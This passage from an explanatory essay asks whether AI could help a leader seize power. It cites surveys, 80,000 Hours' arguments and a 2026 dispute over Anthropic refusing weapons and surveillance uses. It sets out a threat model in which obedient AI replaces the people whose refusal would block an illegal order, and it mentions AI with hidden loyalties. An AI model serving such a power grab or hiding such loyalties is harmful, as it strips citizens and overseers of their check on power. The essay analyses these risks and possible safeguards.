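A leader's supporters have less reason than his opponents to imagine this. Karpa also cites surveys that asked partisans whether they would support someone protesting without a permit against the opposing party. In late 2022, about 30% of both Democrats and Republicans said yes. Three years later, with Trump in office, more than 40% of Democrats and less than 20% of Republicans did. Republicans had little reason to protest against a party that was out of power, so these answers don't show how they would react if their own president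 seized power. But the answers do suggest that the people most ready to protest are mostly on the side the government would be watching.

### When a leader needs fewer people

80,000 Hours argues that if AI did all economic and military work, the public would have no labor to withhold and no force to match the government's. A leader could then stay in power even if nearly everyone opposed them.

AI that can replace all human workers could be a long way off. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for automating every occupation until 2116. The heads of several AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. But even a leader with fully automated security forces would be vulnerable to strikes if people still ran the hospitals, farms and ports.

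AI could weaken resistance well before it replaces everyone. Suppose an illegal order takes 50 people to carry out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI reduces the number to 5, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In reality, people influence one another, and one refusal may not stop the order. The leader could also choose the five most loyal followers, making refusal even less likely.

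The recent protest cases seemed to weaken the pessimistic argument, because Yoon and Netanyahu lost the cooperation of people they needed even though they kept most of their parties' voters. Obedient AI would strengthen that argument, because a leader who had it would need fewer such people.

An AI system might refuse to help with a power grab. Developers could train it to follow the law, and outside auditors could test it for hidden loyalties. A system that reliably rejected illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a soldier who is afraid to disobey. 80,000 Hours expects many powerful people to resist a power grab because they would lose their own influence, and thinks some leaders may hesitate to use AI that could act against them. Competition between AI companies might also prevent any one group from getting far ahead.

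A dispute in 2026 showed how a developer's refusal might work. Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products, The Washington Times reported. In a February poll of 1,976 adults, 47% considered penalizing Anthropic government overreach, while 29% considered it necessary for national security, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, 45% to 35%.

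These totals don't show how many of Trump's own supporters sided with the company. A government may find it easier to buy AI from another supplier than to replace an army that refuses orders. One company's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard unless its competitors refuse too, or the law bans that use regardless of supplier.

If resistance would fail once the leader has the systems he needs, people have to object while he is still acquiring them. They would be reacting to a new database, a contract for police drones or a change in who commands the drones, each of which might have a legitimate purpose. The candidate-choice experiments suggest that most supporters would not change their vote over such small steps. So the second premise need not be true of the final seizure of power, as long as the preparations look ordinary.

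Some supporters might object sooner for fear of what the other party would do with the same tools. Karpa and Rochlitz warn of a "ratchet effect", in which surveillance systems outlast the government that built them and make a return to democracy harder. A Republican who trusts her president with a database of protesters may not trust the next Democratic president with it, and the surveys on data collection suggest that many people think this way. But this concern would do little to persuade a supporter who expected her party to stay in power for good.
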